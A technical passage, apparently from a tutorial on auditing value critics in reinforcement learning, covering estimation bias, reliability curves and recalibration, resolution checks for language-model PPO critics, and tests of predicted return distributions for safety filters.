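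Their remedy, Double DQN, selects the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from an older copy of the network. In the ten-action example, a second, fully independent set of estimates would give the selected action an average estimate of 0 instead of 1.54. The older copy is not independent of the current network, so the correction is only partial. Double DQN still raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 percent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

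Fujimoto and colleagues found clear overestimation in continuous control while the DDPG algorithm learned to move two simulated walking robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the mean discounted return of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the training memory. Double DQN's remedy barely helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the two networks stayed nearly the same. Fujimoto and colleagues' own algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller prediction in the target. This target may be too low, but they consider underestimation less harmful because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors spread less.

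*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared predictions with achieved returns in 57 Atari games and found that Double DQN still overestimated in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge. Training two value functions to evaluate each other's choices reduced overestimation in 42 games. When the two functions shared no layers, the estimates often became too low, and the agents scored somewhat worse than those with shared layers. An auditor therefore can't infer the direction of the error from the algorithm's family and has to measure it.

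A critic that predicts the whole return distribution is also prone to overestimation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *D2 Actor Critic*, describe the bias as affecting entire regions of the distribution. They train two distributional critics and keep the distribution with the lower mean. This improved performance on three simulated locomotion tasks, which is indirect evidence about the accuracy of the predictions. Because the rule compares only means, it would choose a prediction of a certain return of 84 over one with a mean of 85 and a 5 percent chance of losing 200.

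The measurements in Atari and walking robots are averages over many states. They can show that a critic is too optimistic overall, but an average error of 5 may come from an error of 5 in every state or from an error of 500 in one state out of a hundred and zero in the rest.

### Critics that underestimate cost

Predicted costs are biased the other way, towards underestimation. If training selects the action with the lowest predicted cost, it favours actions whose costs are underestimated. For ten actions that all have a true cost of 5 and unit Gaussian errors, the selected estimate averages 3.46. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why this matters more than the same error in a reward critic. Errors in predicted reward do no harm as long as the actions stay in the right order, but a cost limit is an absolute number, so underestimation can make a policy that violates the limit appear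 to respect it.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' predicted costs with true values in CPO and PID Lagrangian, two established methods for training under a cost limit. They computed the true values by averaging discounted costs over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In several environments, both methods' critics consistently predicted too little cost during training. They attribute the gap to minimisation over noisy estimates. The comparison is good evidence that the gap exists, but it does not isolate the cause, since a critic that lags behind a policy with rising costs would also predict too little.

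One way to counter a critic's underestimation of costs is to store unsafe states in memory and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. The weight of this extra cost rises when the critic's estimates fall below the costs of sampled trajectories and falls when the estimates are too high. Because the extra cost is not part of the actual costs, an auditor who compares the critic's estimates with those costs should expect some overestimation near the stored states.

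Another remedy reverses TD3's rule. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) trains several cost critics and uses the highest prediction. The shield subtracts this prediction from the remaining cost budget and makes an action less likely if the result is negative. With a budget of 10 and predictions of 7, 8 and 12, the result is −2, so the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14. On all five benchmarks, the shielded agent's average cost was equal to or lower than that of an existing safe method, and on four it earned more reward.

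Taking the highest of several predictions doesn't always offset the selection effect. In the example with ten equally costly actions, if each action has two independent critics and the system uses the higher prediction, the lowest of the ten estimates is still 0.67 below the true cost on average. It takes four critics to bring the bias to about zero. Critics that learn from the same data make similar errors, so in practice four may not be enough. A cost critic that reuses reward code with TD3's minimum would underestimate the cost more than a single critic would.

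Discounting alone can produce a similar gap when estimates are compared with undiscounted outcomes, because it makes distant failures look unlikely. When the estimate is a probability of success, discounting makes distant successes look unlikely instead, so the estimate errs on the safe side. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares estimates from a discounted recursion with the true probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region, and reports that a compensation factor makes the estimates much less conservative.

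### Building a reliability curve

A critic's predictions can be right on average even when its high predictions are too high and its low predictions are too low. A reliability curve shows the error at each level of prediction. The auditor runs the policy on held-out episodes, records the critic's prediction and the subsequent return at each state, and groups the states into bins by prediction. Each bin gives one point, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the mean return on the vertical axis. A calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. For predicted reward, points below the diagonal mean overestimation. For predicted cost or failure, points above the diagonal are the dangerous ones because they mean underestimation.

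The choice of bins matters when failures are rare. Ten equal-width bins between 0 and 1 would put predictions of 0.001 and 0.09 together, although a filter may treat them differently. It is better to use bins with equal numbers of states, or edges such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, and to place one edge at the filter's threshold.

The intervals around the points have to allow for the fact that states from one episode share much of their future. Suppose a bin holds 10,000 states from 200 episodes, 50 from each, and 5 percent of them precede a failure. If the states were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about ±0.4 percentage points. If all 50 states in an episode share the same outcome, there are really only 200 observations, and the interval is about ±3 points. Between these extremes, an approximate effective sample size is

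$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of states, $m$ is the number per episode and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two states in the same episode. Even with $\rho = 0.2$, the 10,000 states are worth only about 930.

The statistical bootstrap handles this without an estimate of $\rho$. The auditor draws 200 episodes at random, with replacement, from the original 200, keeps all the states of each drawn episode together, and recomputes the curve. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results at each point form the interval. Like the standard error formula, the bootstrap wrongly gives an interval of zero width when all the outcomes in a bin are the same, as in a bin without failures.

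### Recalibration with a monotone function

If the curve departs from the diagonal, the auditor can correct the predictions without retraining the critic. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function from old predictions to new ones that has the smallest squared error. It goes through the states in order of prediction. Whenever a group has a lower average outcome than the group before it, the method merges the two and assigns them their combined average. The table shows an invented example for a failure critic, with 1,000 states per bin.

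| Mean prediction | Observed failure rate | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The second and third bins are in the wrong order, so both are assigned their common average. A filter that blocks anything above 0.05 would have let the second bin through before the averaging but now blocks it.

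That filter could have achieved the same result by lowering its threshold to about 0.02 on the old predictions. The same is true of any monotone recalibration, which can correct the level of the predictions but can't reverse the order of two states or separate states that had the same prediction. It also leaves the critic's ranking of actions within a state unchanged, apart from ties, so it won't repair a policy that prefers the wrong action because of maximisation bias.

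If none of the 500 states with the lowest predicted risk preceded a failure, isotonic regression assigns them a failure probability of exactly 0, although a sample of that size can't rule out a rare failure. The recalibrated critic would then be more confident than before in the region where a filter never intervenes. The auditor also needs to test the recalibrated critic on new episodes, because it will almost automatically match the data used to fit it. If the new predictions change what the filter blocks, they also change the policy, so the test episodes have to be collected with the new filter in place.

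### Calibration as a training method in driving

In some recent work, "calibration" means something other than agreement between predictions and average outcomes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, use "value calibration" for a way of tying a driving critic to recorded returns. Their training pushes down the estimated values of actions the policy might take, to prevent overestimation where data is scarce. An earlier method, Cal-QL, stops this pressure abruptly once the estimate $Q$ falls below the return $b$ that the recorded behaviour earned. Li, Wang and colleagues fade it out gradually, in proportion to

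$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q-b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the predicted standard deviation of the return. At $Q = b$ the pressure is half its full strength, and one standard deviation below it is 16 percent.

They tested the method in a driving simulator, on 20 road layouts not used in the offline training. The car arrived with no safety violations in 92 percent of trials without value calibration, 98 percent with the abrupt version, and 100 percent with the gradual version. They also tested a small uncrewed ground vehicle on a course it had not trained on. It succeeded in 95 percent of 20 trials, against 90 percent for the best alternative, a difference of one trial.

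These tests show that the method improves driving in simulation, but checking whether states with a predicted return of 300 earn 300 on average would take a reliability curve. The recorded returns come partly from trips on which a safety filter corrected the car's actions, and the critic's targets also assume that filter. The simulator arrival rates come from tests with the filter's corrections switched off, so a reliability curve built from those tests would compare the critic's predictions with the returns of a different system.

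### A dangerous minority in a calibrated group

The earlier critic that predicted 0.05 for every state would have a perfect reliability curve, and so can one that misses a much smaller group. Suppose a critic gives 10,000 states a failure probability of 0.6 percent. Of these, 9,900 have a true risk of 0.1 percent and 100 have a true risk of 50 percent. The expected number of failures is

$$9{,}900 \times 0.001 + 100 \times 0.5 = 59.9$$

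which is almost exactly the 60 that the critic predicts. The 100 dangerous states cause five-sixths of the failures, at more than 80 times the predicted risk, and a filter with a threshold of 1 percent blocks none of them.

Testing more states of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because the average is correct. Narrower bins won't help either, since all the predictions are identical. Isotonic regression would leave them at about 0.6 percent.

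Repeated rollouts can reveal the mixture. If the auditor runs each state once, about 60 rollouts fail. The auditor can then run each of those 60 states 20 more times, for another 1,200 rollouts. If every state had a risk of 0.6 percent, about 7 of the new rollouts would fail. With the mixture, about 500 would fail, nearly all of them from the dangerous minority of states. This method requires a simulator and a first round large enough to include some of those dangerous states.

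### Calibration within subgroups

Without restarts, the auditor can look for a feature that the dangerous states share and draw a separate reliability curve for the states that have it. Suppose the 100 dangerous states all involve a wet floor, as do 200 ordinary ones. For these 300 states the critic predicts about 2 failures, but about 50 occur, an error that was invisible in the whole group. Recalibrating separately for wet and dry floors would raise the prediction for wet floors to about 17 percent. This correction uses information missing from the critic's prediction, so a single monotone function of that prediction couldn't make it. But separate recalibration still gives the same 17 percent to the 200 harmless wet states and to the 100 where the risk is 50 percent.

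Every audit can examine one important subgroup, the actions that the system selects. In the ten-action example, the error averages 0 over all ten actions but 1.54 for the selected action. A critic that looks accurate on a random sample of actions can therefore be too optimistic about the selected ones. For a safety filter, the corresponding subgroup is the actions it lets through.

Subgroup checks only work if someone has recorded the right feature. If nobody recorded whether the floor was wet, the auditor can only split the states by features unrelated to the danger, such as the time of day. Each group will then contain its share of dangerous states and look calibrated. Testing every combination of features soon leaves too little data in each group. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, with fewer than ten of the 10,000 states in each on average. At the usual 5 percent significance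 level, testing that many groups would also produce up to about 50 false alarms. A stricter standard called multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large, specified collection, including groups that overlap. It covers more cases than a few hand-picked subgroups, but errors on dangerous states can still average out if no group in the collection isolates those states.

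## Estimates that are right on average but cannot tell states apart

A value function can be calibrated even if it gives a dangerous minority of states the same prediction as harmless ones, so an auditor also has to measure how well its predictions separate states.

### Splitting the squared error

Let $f$ be the critic's prediction for a state, $Y$ the observed outcome, and $\bar{y}(f)$ the average outcome among all states with that prediction. The mean squared error splits into three parts:

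$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-\bar{y}(f))^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}(\bar{y}(f))}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The Murphy decomposition expresses a critic's mean squared error as calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the reliability curve and the diagonal. Resolution is the variance of the average outcome across predictions. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every critic that an auditor tests on the same states.

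Some of the uncertainty about the outcome $Y$ is reducible. If $V$ is a state's true value and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of outcomes from that state, then $\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(V) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$. A perfect critic has a resolution of $\text{Var}(V)$, so the only uncertainty left is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, which is due to chance.

In the earlier example of 1,000 states, 900 never lead to failure and 100 lead to it half the time. The base rate, or overall frequency of failure, is 0.05, and the uncertainty is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$.

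| Critic | Prediction for safe states | Prediction for dangerous states | Calibration error | Resolution | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.037 | 0.0225 | 0.062 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.025 |

The constant critic is perfectly calibrated, but a filter can't use it to tell dangerous states from safe ones because it gives every state the same prediction. The miscalibrated critic has a higher squared error, yet a filter that used its predictions with a threshold of 0.3 would block exactly the 100 dangerous states. Recalibration would turn the miscalibrated critic into the perfect one, but it can't help the constant critic.

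Small samples make it easy to overestimate resolution, because noise in the bin averages looks like a difference between states. If a critic's predictions were random numbers and the auditor sorted these states into bins of 20 by prediction, the apparent resolution would be about $0.0475/20$, or 0.0024, although the true resolution would be zero.

### Partial answers as states

Language models are convenient for studying resolution because they are easy to restart. Many critics in this field come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes a solution to a problem and earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the reference value of a partial answer is the share of sampled continuations that succeed. The critic predicts this value at every token, which is a word or part of a word.

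PPO uses the critic to estimate which tokens helped. A token that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 should be reinforced, and one that lowers it to 0.1 should not. A critic that gives every state in an answer the same value can't show which tokens helped, even if it separates easy problems from hard ones. An audit therefore needs to check separately how well the critic distinguishes between problems and between states within an answer.

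### Good overall scores and poor rankings

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, audited a PPO critic during the training of DeepSeekMath 7B, an older mathematical language model, on competition problems. They estimated a reference value for each reasoning step from 256 continuations, giving a standard error of about 0.03 or less, and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The share of accurate predictions started low and rose to 65 percent. Noise in the reference explains only part of the shortfall, because even at a true value of 0.5, where the noise is greatest, a perfect critic's predictions would count as accurate about 88 percent of the time. The critic often gave high values to states with almost no chance of success, and low values to states that were almost certain to succeed.

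The critic's rankings were worse. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from one partial answer and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. For most of training, it did little better than random guessing. Near ties between steps can't be the main reason for this. Some comparisons probably were near ties, because most steps in these solutions hardly change the chance of success, but averages over a few sampled continuations (nine per state by default) still identified the best step with high accuracy.

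A standard check had given no warning. Explained variance compares the critic's squared error with that of a constant prediction:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat{v}_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the reference value, $\hat{v}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{v}$ the mean reference value. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as evidence of a well-trained critic. A likely explanation is that the critic separated easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the variance of the true values is 0.15, of which 0.12 lies between problems and 0.03 between states of the same problem. A critic that predicts each problem's average success rate and ignores the partial answer has an explained variance of $0.12/0.15 = 0.8$, yet it can't rank next steps at all.

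The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer, while the sampled estimates became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the early steps of an answer resemble the training data and the later ones vary too much for the critic to generalise. When they replaced the critic with sampled values and changed nothing else, the model matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps.

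### Comparison with the group average

The average success rate of several complete answers to the same problem is a harder baseline to beat than one constant for all problems. GRPO, an alternative to PPO that has no critic, uses this group average for every token. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the State Value Estimation Benchmark, which compares such estimates with sampled values. Its first test used about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 partial answers, with 20 continuations from each partial answer. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stayed fixed while the critic trained on recorded answers.

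The group average of 40 answers had a mean absolute error of 0.164. The critic's error was 0.161 on unseen data and 0.152 on its training data. When the training targets included some of the critic's own later predictions, its error on unseen data was 0.169, slightly worse than the group average. Similar errors alone do not prove that the critic ignores the partial answer, because matching the average of 40 answers to an unseen problem takes some skill. But the critic's individual predictions also clustered around the group average, most tightly on its training data.

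Some of the reported error could be noise in the references. A second test, with a 3-billion-parameter model, permits a rough estimate. On the same kind of problem, a single continuation, scored 0 or 1, missed the 20-continuation reference by 0.223 on average. For a state with true value $p$, the expected gap is $2p(1-p)$, so $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.11. The standard error of a reference is then typically about

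$$\sqrt{\frac{0.11}{20}} \approx 0.075$$

If the noise is roughly normal, a perfect critic would have a mean absolute error of about 0.06 at most. The real critic's error in this test was 0.159, and the group average's was 0.175. If the critic's own error is also roughly normal and is independent of the noise, the squares of the two mean absolute errors add, so the critic's error without noise would be $\sqrt{0.159^2 - 0.06^2}$, or about 0.147. Noise inflates the critic's error by only about 0.01.

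In all five of the benchmark's subject areas, the critic's prediction was more accurate than an estimate from one continuation from the state but less accurate than the average of two, even though the critic had trained on the test data. An auditor who repeats this comparison should draw the continuations compared with the critic separately from those used in the reference, because sharing them would make sampling look more accurate than it is.

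Chen and colleagues got better estimates without generating new continuations. They averaged the outcomes of recorded answers to the same problem, giving more weight to answers whose internal representations in the language model resembled that of the partial answer. On general mathematics problems, this method had an error of 0.145, compared with 0.187 for the critic. Unpredictable outcomes therefore do not fully explain the critic's low resolution.

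### How training can flatten a critic

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* calls the problem value flattening: sampled values change sharply within an answer while the critic's predictions stay nearly level. It traces part of the cause to the training loss. Suppose the discount is 1 and the only reward is the final outcome $R$. When the critic learns from complete answers, every one of the $T$ tokens then has the same target, $R$. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ the average prediction over the answer. Writing $v_t - R$ as $(v_t - \bar{v}) + (\bar{v} - R)$ and squaring gives

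$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-\bar{v})^2 + (\bar{v}-R)^2$$

because the deviations from $\bar{v}$ sum to zero and the cross term vanishes. The first term on the right is the variance of the predictions within the answer. Training can therefore lower the loss on an answer by making the predictions flatter, whatever the true values are.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 until the model chooses a method halfway through an answer, and then becomes 1 or 0. The correct predictions for an answer that succeeds are 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second, which give a loss of 0.125. Predicting 0.75 throughout gives a lower loss of 0.0625.

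Correct predictions still have a lower average loss than flat ones when both outcomes are counted. Half of the answers with the same beginning fail, and the critic has to give that beginning a single prediction. Over both outcomes, the correct predictions have a loss of 0.125, while the best flat prediction, 0.5 throughout, has a loss of 0.25. The penalty is a problem mainly when the critic rarely trains on different outcomes from the same partial answer, as is usual with long texts, where almost every partial answer occurs once.

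The similarity of neighbouring states adds to the flattening. They differ by one token, so an update that raises the prediction for one raises it for the other by nearly as much. The study found that the critic's gradients (the directions in which training adjusts its parameters) were very similar for nearby tokens and less similar for distant ones.

A similar effect appears outside language in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a small grid with holes and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. Reaching the goal earns 1, and falling into a hole or running out of time earns 0, so the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from there. When the researchers enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's predictions became smoother across squares and less accurate. The larger grid also left less training per square, so the experiment can't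 separate the effect of size from that of limited data.

To counter the flattening, the researchers trained the critic at only three positions per answer, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, with one more near the end of long answers. Compared with normal PPO, the squared error in the value changes within an answer fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent at those positions. These figures don't completely isolate the critic's effect, because the new critic was trained at these same positions and each critic was compared with the values of its own policy. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. With three randomly placed positions, the smaller model scored 36.6 percent, slightly below normal PPO. Random positions also restrict the variance penalty to three predictions,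 so spacing or coverage of the later text must matter as well.

A critic's overall discrimination can improve while flattening gets worse. In the study, the critic's average prediction for an answer became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones during normal PPO training, but the share of the predictions' variance that lay within answers fell.

### Predictions that move the wrong way

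In an example from *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a correct step about an equation and then wrongly claimed that $x=0$ was its only solution. The chance of success, estimated by sampling, fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. A monitor that raises an alarm when predicted success drops by 0.2 would have missed this change from nearly certain success to nearly certain failure.

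The researchers checked how common this was while training an 8-billion-parameter model. They used eight answers to each of 64 problems and ran 128 continuations from each of nine positions per answer. The critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value between neighbouring positions in 50.34 percent of cases at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

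Some of the sampled changes are only noise, whose direction no critic can predict. In a comparison of critics under a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues also reported results for changes larger than one standard error. The standard critic matched the direction of 51.2 percent of these, with a 95 percent interval from 49.6 to 52.7. About a third of pure-noise differences also exceed one standard error, so agreement on real changes may be somewhat further from 50 percent.

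Their own critic builds up the value token by token. The odds of success are $V/(1-V)$. By Bayes' rule, a token $a_t$ changes the logarithm of the true odds by

$$\log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

If a token is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, it triples the odds of success, which would raise a value from 0.5 to 0.75. The critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum to a probability. Training still uses only the final outcome, so the learned numbers need not match the true ratios.

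This critic agreed with 53.9 percent of the changes larger than one standard error, which is better than the standard critic but not much better than guessing. But training with it raised average mathematics scores on two models by 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points over PPO. So a large improvement in the policy is weak evidence that the critic's individual predictions are reliable enough for a safety monitor.

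Wang and colleagues report a bigger gain, of 15 to 20 percentage points, for the sign of the advantage, which here is the final outcome minus the predicted value. This measure is less informative about resolution than it looks, because when the outcome is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies strictly between them, the sign depends only on the outcome. The critic and the sampled reference can disagree on the sign only when one of their values is 0, 1 or outside that range.

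### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. Chen and colleagues describe such models mainly as checkers of correct reasoning. But Kazemnejad and colleagues note that some researchers generate the training labels automatically from sampled continuations, and a model trained on those labels may predict whether the solution will eventually succeed rather than whether the step is correct.

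The probability that a step leads to a correct answer can differ from whether the step itself is correct. Suppose a solution contains a sign error that the language model corrects in 90 percent of continuations. A score of 0.9 then predicts success accurately but is far too high as a judgement of the step. Flawed reasoning can also reach a correct answer by luck, since a random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time.

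An auditor testing for overestimation on flawed reasoning needs both human judgements of the steps and sampled continuations. If flawed steps score high and their continuations usually succeed, the model may have learned its target well, but the target is wrong for checking the reasoning. If the continuations usually fail, the model's prediction of success is also wrong. The same distinction applies when an agent breaks a safety rule but completes its task, because a score for task success will count that run as good.

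### Tests for low resolution

The cheapest test compares the critic with a constant baseline through the skill score

$$1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the critic}}{\text{squared error of the baseline}}$$

which equals the explained variance when the baseline is the overall mean. The auditor should first subtract the average noise of the reference values from both errors. If the critic's error is 0.03, the baseline's is 0.04 and the noise contributes 0.01 to each, the corrected skill is 0.33 instead of 0.25. It's also worth using a baseline specific to the situation, such as the average success rate for the same problem or the average failure rate from the same starting position of a robot. A critic with high skill against the overall mean and none against the specific baseline can't detect what changes during a run.

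For changes within an episode, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* splits the critic's error over $m$ states as follows, with $q_t$ as the reference value and $\bar{q}$ as its average over the episode:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_t (v_t-q_t)^2 = (\bar{v}-\bar{q})^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_t \big[(v_t-\bar{v})-(q_t-\bar{q})\big]^2$$

Suppose the true value is 0.9 in the first half of an episode and 0.1 in the second. A critic that always predicts 0.5 gets the episode's average right but has a mean squared error of 0.16, all of it from missing the change within the episode. Separating error in the average from error in the changes is different from separating calibration from resolution, because a critic whose predictions move in the right direction but too far also has error in the changes, and that is a calibration error.

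An average over all changes can hide the few that matter for safety, so the auditor should look at the largest drops in sampled value separately. With 128 continuations at each of two positions, the standard error of a change is at most about 0.06. Wang and colleagues had 4,096 pairs of neighbouring positions per checkpoint. Among that many, noise alone could push up to about 200 changes beyond two standard errors, but only about 11 beyond three. Noise is also likely to have exaggerated the largest drops, so the auditor has to measure them again with new continuations. The auditor can then count how often the critic's prediction fell by at least half as much.

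To test how well a critic ranks sibling actions, meaning alternatives in the same state, the auditor estimates a reference value for each action and checks which one the critic ranks first. Regret, the value of the best action minus the value of the critic's choice, is more informative than a count of correct first choices. If the best action is worth 0.80, choosing one worth 0.79 gives a regret of 0.01 and choosing one worth 0.10 gives a regret of 0.70, but a count treats the two mistakes as equal. The auditor should identify the best action with one set of rollouts and measure regret with another, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The baseline is the average regret of a random choice from the same actions. If the critic's regret is no lower than this, its predictions do not help choose between those actions, even if they are well calibrated.

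## Testing predicted return distributions against sampled returns

A planner that compares actions by CVaR relies on the shape of each predicted return distribution as well as its mean. An auditor can check that shape against returns sampled from the same state, but this requires different tests from those used to check a mean.

### How C51, QR-DQN and IQN represent returns

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, introduced C51, which fixes a grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. The $N$ grid points, called atoms, are

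$$z_i = V_{\min} + (i-1)\,\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{N-1}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N$$

The training target is the reward plus the discounted distribution predicted for the next state. Its values rarely fall exactly on the grid, so they have to be projected onto it. Values beyond the grid are first moved to its nearest end, as *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) describes. The probability of each value is then split between the two nearest atoms. On a grid from 0 to 40, a return of -200 is therefore treated as 0.

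*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the projection leaves the mean unchanged as long as all returns lie within the grid. The projection does, however, add variance. With 51 atoms between 0 and 40, the spacing is 0.8, so a guaranteed return of 1.0 becomes a 75 percent chance of 0.8 and a 25 percent chance of 1.6. This raises the variance from zero to 0.12. One projection can add up to 0.16, and bootstrapping repeats the projection at every step. With a discount of 0.99, the added variance can build up to $0.16/(1-0.99^2)$, or about 8, in an environment with no randomness.

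Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) introduced QR-DQN in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. The network has $N$ outputs, each a learned return with a fixed probability of $1/N$. Output $i$ estimates the quantile at level $(i-0.5)/N$. For level $\tau$, the training loss adds $\tau$ for each unit by which a return exceeds the prediction and $1-\tau$ for each unit by which it falls short. At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is therefore lowest when 10 percent of returns lie below the prediction.

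The lowest quantile level in a QR-DQN critic with 51 quantiles is about 1 percent, so the critic can miss rarer outcomes. Suppose a policy earns 100 in 99.5 percent of runs and loses 10,000 in the rest. The mean is 49.5, but all 51 quantiles are exactly 100. Even with no learning error, the critic would predict a return of 100 with certainty.

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) trained a network (IQN) that takes a state and any level between 0 and 1, and outputs the return at that quantile for each action. Its accuracy depends on the network's size and amount of training instead of a fixed number of quantiles. A user can estimate $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ by averaging the outputs for random levels between 0 and 0.1. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for costs,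 but averages over the highest levels because high costs are the dangerous ones.

Better Atari scores don't show that the predicted distributions are accurate. All three algorithms improved on earlier scores, and DeepMind (2017) credited C51's results largely to the agent's ability to model its own randomness. But Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, points to later work in which distributional training helped even when the agent used only the mean. Prasad also cites *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) for the result that the kind of bootstrapping QR-DQN uses can converge to a distribution other than the true one.

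A predicted distribution can be wrong even when its mean is correct. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) compared predictions with sampled returns in a simple chain of states. One training method could collapse to a degenerate distribution while its mean stayed comparable to the means of methods that fitted the returns well.

### Quantile coverage and the probability integral transform

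The simplest test counts how many returns fall below a predicted quantile. If $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ sampled returns and $\hat F_t$ the predicted cumulative distribution for its state, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{y_t \le \hat F_t^{-1}(\alpha)\}$$

should be close to $\alpha$. Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, computed this share at 100 equally spaced levels and averaged the absolute differences from $\alpha$. For one state with 2,000 rollouts, about 200 returns should fall below the predicted 0.1 quantile, with a standard error of 13. If 300 do, bad outcomes are more common than predicted.

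The probability integral transform checks all quantile levels at once. For each sampled return $y$, the auditor computes $u = \hat F(y)$, the predicted probability of doing no better than $y$. If the prediction is right and returns are continuous, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Piles at both ends mean the predicted distribution is too narrow, and a hump in the middle means it is too wide. A pile only near 0 means returns are worse than predicted.

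Both tests need an adjustment when many returns are identical, as often happens in games. If a state always returns 5 and the critic predicts exactly that, every return lies at or below every quantile, so coverage is 100 percent at all levels and $u$ is always 1. The usual correction is to draw $u$ at random between the predicted probability of a return below $y$ and that of a return of at most $y$. This makes $u$ uniform again for this correct prediction.

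Pooling over states weakens the test. Suppose half the states have returns spread evenly from 0 to 50 and the other half from 50 to 100. A critic that predicts an even spread from 0 to 100 everywhere has perfect pooled coverage but is wrong in every state. A stricter standard requires outcomes to match the prediction within each group of cases that share a predicted distribution. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) explains that this is usually too hard to impose because there are so many possible distributions, so researchers settle for quantiles that are correct on average. An auditor who can restart a simulator from a chosen state can test each state separately.

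### Scores and distances

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works even with a single recorded return per state. For a predicted distribution $F$ and an observed return $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

If returns follow a distribution $G$, the average score of a predicted distribution $F$ is $\int (F-G)^2\,dx + \int G(1-G)\,dx$. The first term is zero when $F=G$, so the true distribution has the lowest average score. That score is generally above zero because the second term comes from the randomness of the returns and doesn't depend on the prediction.

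The 1-Wasserstein distance compares two whole distributions through their quantile functions:

$$W_1(F,G) = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\right|du$$

For two samples of equal size, the auditor sorts both and averages the absolute differences between returns of the same rank. The result is in units of reward.

The table applies these measures to the earlier policy that earns 100 in 95 percent of runs and loses 200 in the rest.

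| Prediction | Error in the mean | Average CRPS | $W_1$ from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 0 | 14.25 | 0 |
| 85 for certain | 0 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 100 for certain | 15 | 15.0 | 15 |

The second prediction would pass a check of the mean, but both distribution measures show that it is wrong. The third prediction omits the disaster, yet its CRPS is within about 5 percent of the best possible because the score gives little weight to rare outcomes.

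### Why identical distributions look different

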